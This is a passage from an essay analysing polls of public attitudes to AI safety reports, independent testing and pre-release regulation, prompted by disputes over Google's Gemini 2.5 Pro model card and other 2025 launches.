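Overall AI use rose in the months after the launches of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and GPT-4.1, a period that included the launch of Grok 4. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who used AI every day in their personal lives was 14% in April 2025, 19% in August and 21% in November. The share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. This may suggest that missing safety reports did not alarm the public enough to reduce overall use.

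The figures rule out a general boycott, but they cover AI as a whole. Someone who gave up Grok for a rival would still count as a user, and the loss of a few thousand Gemini users would not be noticeable among millions of new ones. Sales and user numbers for each product around the dates of the disputes would be better evidence, though other events would affect them too. For example, Grok made antisemitic posts the day before Grok 4's launch, so a fall in its use that week could have had little to do with the missing report.

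Continued use doesn't prove that people were satisfied. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), yet more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. People who distrust a product may still use it because it is convenient, because their employer wants them to, or because every alternative seems as bad.

Concern about safety can also change how people use a product. In interviews by Cao and colleagues, uncertainty about security and privacy made people less willing to use AI for high-stakes purposes and was part of the reason some gave up a tool. Someone who stops showing a chatbot medical records but still asks it for recipes every day remains a daily user in NORC's figures.

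### Cars, planes and proof of safety

Two of Google's critics compared AI models with products that people already expect to be safe. Sandra Wachter told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. In an interview with TIME, the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, who signed the parliamentarians' letter, imagined a carmaker inviting the public to experiment with a new vehicle and send feedback when they crashed, hit pedestrians or found that "the brakes don't work".

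Croft's point that pedestrians never agreed to take part in a test is a good reply to the word "experimental". But the comparisons with aircraft and cars both imply a need for more than a published report. A regulator must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Carmakers in Europe need approval before they sell a new model, while those in the United States certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall. These systems depend on a required standard and an authority that can act when a product fails to meet it, so passengers don't have to read the test results themselves.

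Wachter's and Croft's comparison with cars is a better argument for regulating releases than for the disclosures they were seeking. A company could publish a perfect safety report on the day of release and still fail their test if the report showed that the model was dangerous. It could also pass without publishing anything if a regulator had examined the model in private and approved it. Wachter began by calling for transparency about what a system can do, and Croft signed a letter that asked for a definition of deployment, a timetable for reports and the names of testers. Neither request would require a company to prove that its model is safe.

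Many people seem to want something like the rules for cars and planes. In the British poll that Parker describes, 89% favoured waiting until products "are proved to be safe". When AIPI described a review process similar to the one for new drugs, 68% of voters preferred a formal safety review and 20% preferred to rely mostly on the companies.

But few people may literally want developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Engineers can test brakes against an agreed standard, but nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose AI model is safe in every use. A strict requirement for proof might therefore stop new releases altogether, an effect that the phrase "even if this slows things down" understates.

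In AIPI's poll, voters' support for a ban on more powerful AI depended heavily on the alternative offered. The ban would temporarily stop anyone from building systems more powerful than today's, until research proved they would be safe. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was compulsory safety measures and security standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. Quinnipiac found something similar when it offered four positions on the pace of development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Most people appear content with serious precautions, short of proof of safety, when a pollster offers them.

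### What people seem to want

The critics may have wanted developers to publish a document, allow an outside check, keep a promise or release a safe product. These wishes overlap, and one person may have all four, but they would lead to different rules.

Keeping promises was central to the letter to Google, but of the expectations discussed here, it has the least evidence of wider public support. None of the polls asked about the Seoul commitments, and people show little enthusiasm for voluntary arrangements. In *UK Compass*, a December 2025 survey of British adults with an effective sample of 2,774, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% preferred to rely on voluntary guidelines. Most people presumably dislike broken promises, but those who want a law are unlikely to be satisfied by a company keeping a voluntary pledge.

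The published document has very broad support in Verasight's poll, but people rarely seem to look for such documents themselves. A safe product is closer to what most people care about, which is probably why they want anything else on the list. But a government can't simply order a company to make a model safe, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the model meets that standard.

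The best-supported conclusion is that people want outsiders to check AI systems. In the Gallup survey, almost twice as many people wanted independent experts to test AI systems as wanted each company to do it. The users whom Cao and colleagues interviewed also asked for independent evaluations. Verasight found equal support for independent review before deployment and for publication, at 89% each, so its poll doesn't show which people value more. Most respondents also want the check to have consequences, since 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

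Many people still want companies to be responsible for safety. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, where people could choose more than one answer, 58% said that AI companies should be most responsible for safety, and 58% said the same of an independent regulator. The two views are compatible, because a company can be responsible for the safety of its models even if a regulator checks them.

People agree less about who should do the inspecting. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28% of American voters said the tech industry itself should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress. In Labow's account of the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well. *UK Compass* found that 80% of people in Britain distrusted their government's ability to control AI, though most wanted it to pass stronger laws.

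This distrust makes published reports more important than their small readership suggests. People who trust neither the company nor the government will not be much reassured if the two privately agree that a model is safe. Publication lets university researchers and campaign groups examine the evidence, and people can then listen to whichever they trust. A report serves this purpose best if it names the outside testers and includes their findings.

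On this reading, the parliamentarians' third demand, that Google say who tests each model and when, came closest to public opinion. Google admitted that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the launch. This admission got far less attention than the 22-day wait for a model card, but it would probably matter more to most people.

None of these polls made people choose between publication and an outside check. A pollster could ask people to choose between a model whose maker had published all the results of its own tests and one that independent experts had tested and approved but whose results remained secret. If most people preferred the second, companies could meet much of the public's demand through confidential independent testing. Campaigners for published reports could then no longer say that publication was what the public wanted most, and would have to rely on the argument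 that it makes testing more honest.
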